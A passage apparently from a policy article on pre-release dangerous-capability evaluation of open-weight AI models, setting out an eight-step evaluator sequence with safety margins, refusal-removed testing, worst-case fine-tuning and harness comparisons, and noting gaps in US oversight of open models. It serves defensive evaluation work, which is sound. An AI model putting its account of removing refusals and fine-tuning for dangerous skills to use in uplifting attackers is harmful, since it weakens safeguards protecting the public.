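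Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for the company's own models, such as CB-1 and CB-2 in biology, but can't restrict what other developers publish. Fixed thresholds are also hard to apply to models that are close to them. Zhang reports that in February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that getting a clear answer with its existing methods might soon be difficult or impossible. A trailing developer with fewer staff and less experience will face the same difficulty once its models reach that level.

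The largest gap is in the American government's voluntary framework, which, according to The Next Web, reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. CAISI already tests open-weight models, but only to inform people about them. Zhang notes that governments have recognised that restricting open releases is one of the strongest safeguards available, but have not said when or how they would do it.

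### A sequence for evaluators

An evaluator could apply these lessons in the following order. Each step needs a safety margin because the weights will remain available long after the tests.

1. Describe the attacker, set the threshold and choose the tests before seeing any results. The attacker's assumed budget should allow for falling costs. If the cost of further training falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for training in general, then work that costs $1 million at release will cost $100,000 a year later. The evaluator should therefore assume at least ten times the budget of the attackers who cause concern today.

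2. Test the model with its refusals out of the way and without further training. If it already crosses the threshold, there is no need to continue. If it fails every attempt, the evaluator needs enough attempts to rule out a low success rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time takes 59 failures in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

3. Repeat the tests with the best available harness and a large token budget. An evaluator who has only a basic harness should assume that someone else will do better. The gap between Z.ai's and NSFOCUS's results on CyberGym suggests a margin of 10 to 16 points on that test.

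4. Look for memorised code, and report the score both with and without the runs it affected. For a decision about release, the higher score is the safer one to use. The lower score is a better guide to how the model will do on unfamiliar software.

5. Carry out worst-case fine-tuning separately for each dangerous skill. If the evaluator can't afford this, the margin should match the largest gain that anyone has achieved by training a similar model further. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported a gain of 30 points in two months. Adding that to Kimi K3's 32.2% gives 62.2%, above the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. K3 would thus have failed a threshold set at Mythos Preview's level, although it scored far below that level as tested.

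6. Repeat the most important tests on the final weights. If the developer has changed nothing since the earlier tests, this step needs no margin. If only an early checkpoint is available, the Mythos Preview case suggests allowing for about four months of further progress.

7. Give existing open-weight models the same harness and, where possible, the same training, then compare them with the new one. The comparison should include a baseline from a fixed date, with a limit on the total increase since then.

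8. If the model fails, restrict it and set a date to review the decision. Since AISI has measured cyber lags as short as four months, a developer that restricts a frontier model should plan for a rival's open one by then. If a trailing developer only delays its release, the delay should last at least as long as defenders need to install fixes.

Adding these margins together would count some gains twice. A better harness and further training may both correct the same weakness, such as giving up too early, and part of Z.ai's 30-point gain may have come from a change of software. A developer that used every margin at its full size would restrict nearly every strong model. It can avoid this by replacing margins with measurements, especially in the fifth step, where the margin is largest. Small developers may not be able to afford a test that costs a million dollars or more, but they could give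 AISI or CAISI the weights before publication and ask them to run the test.
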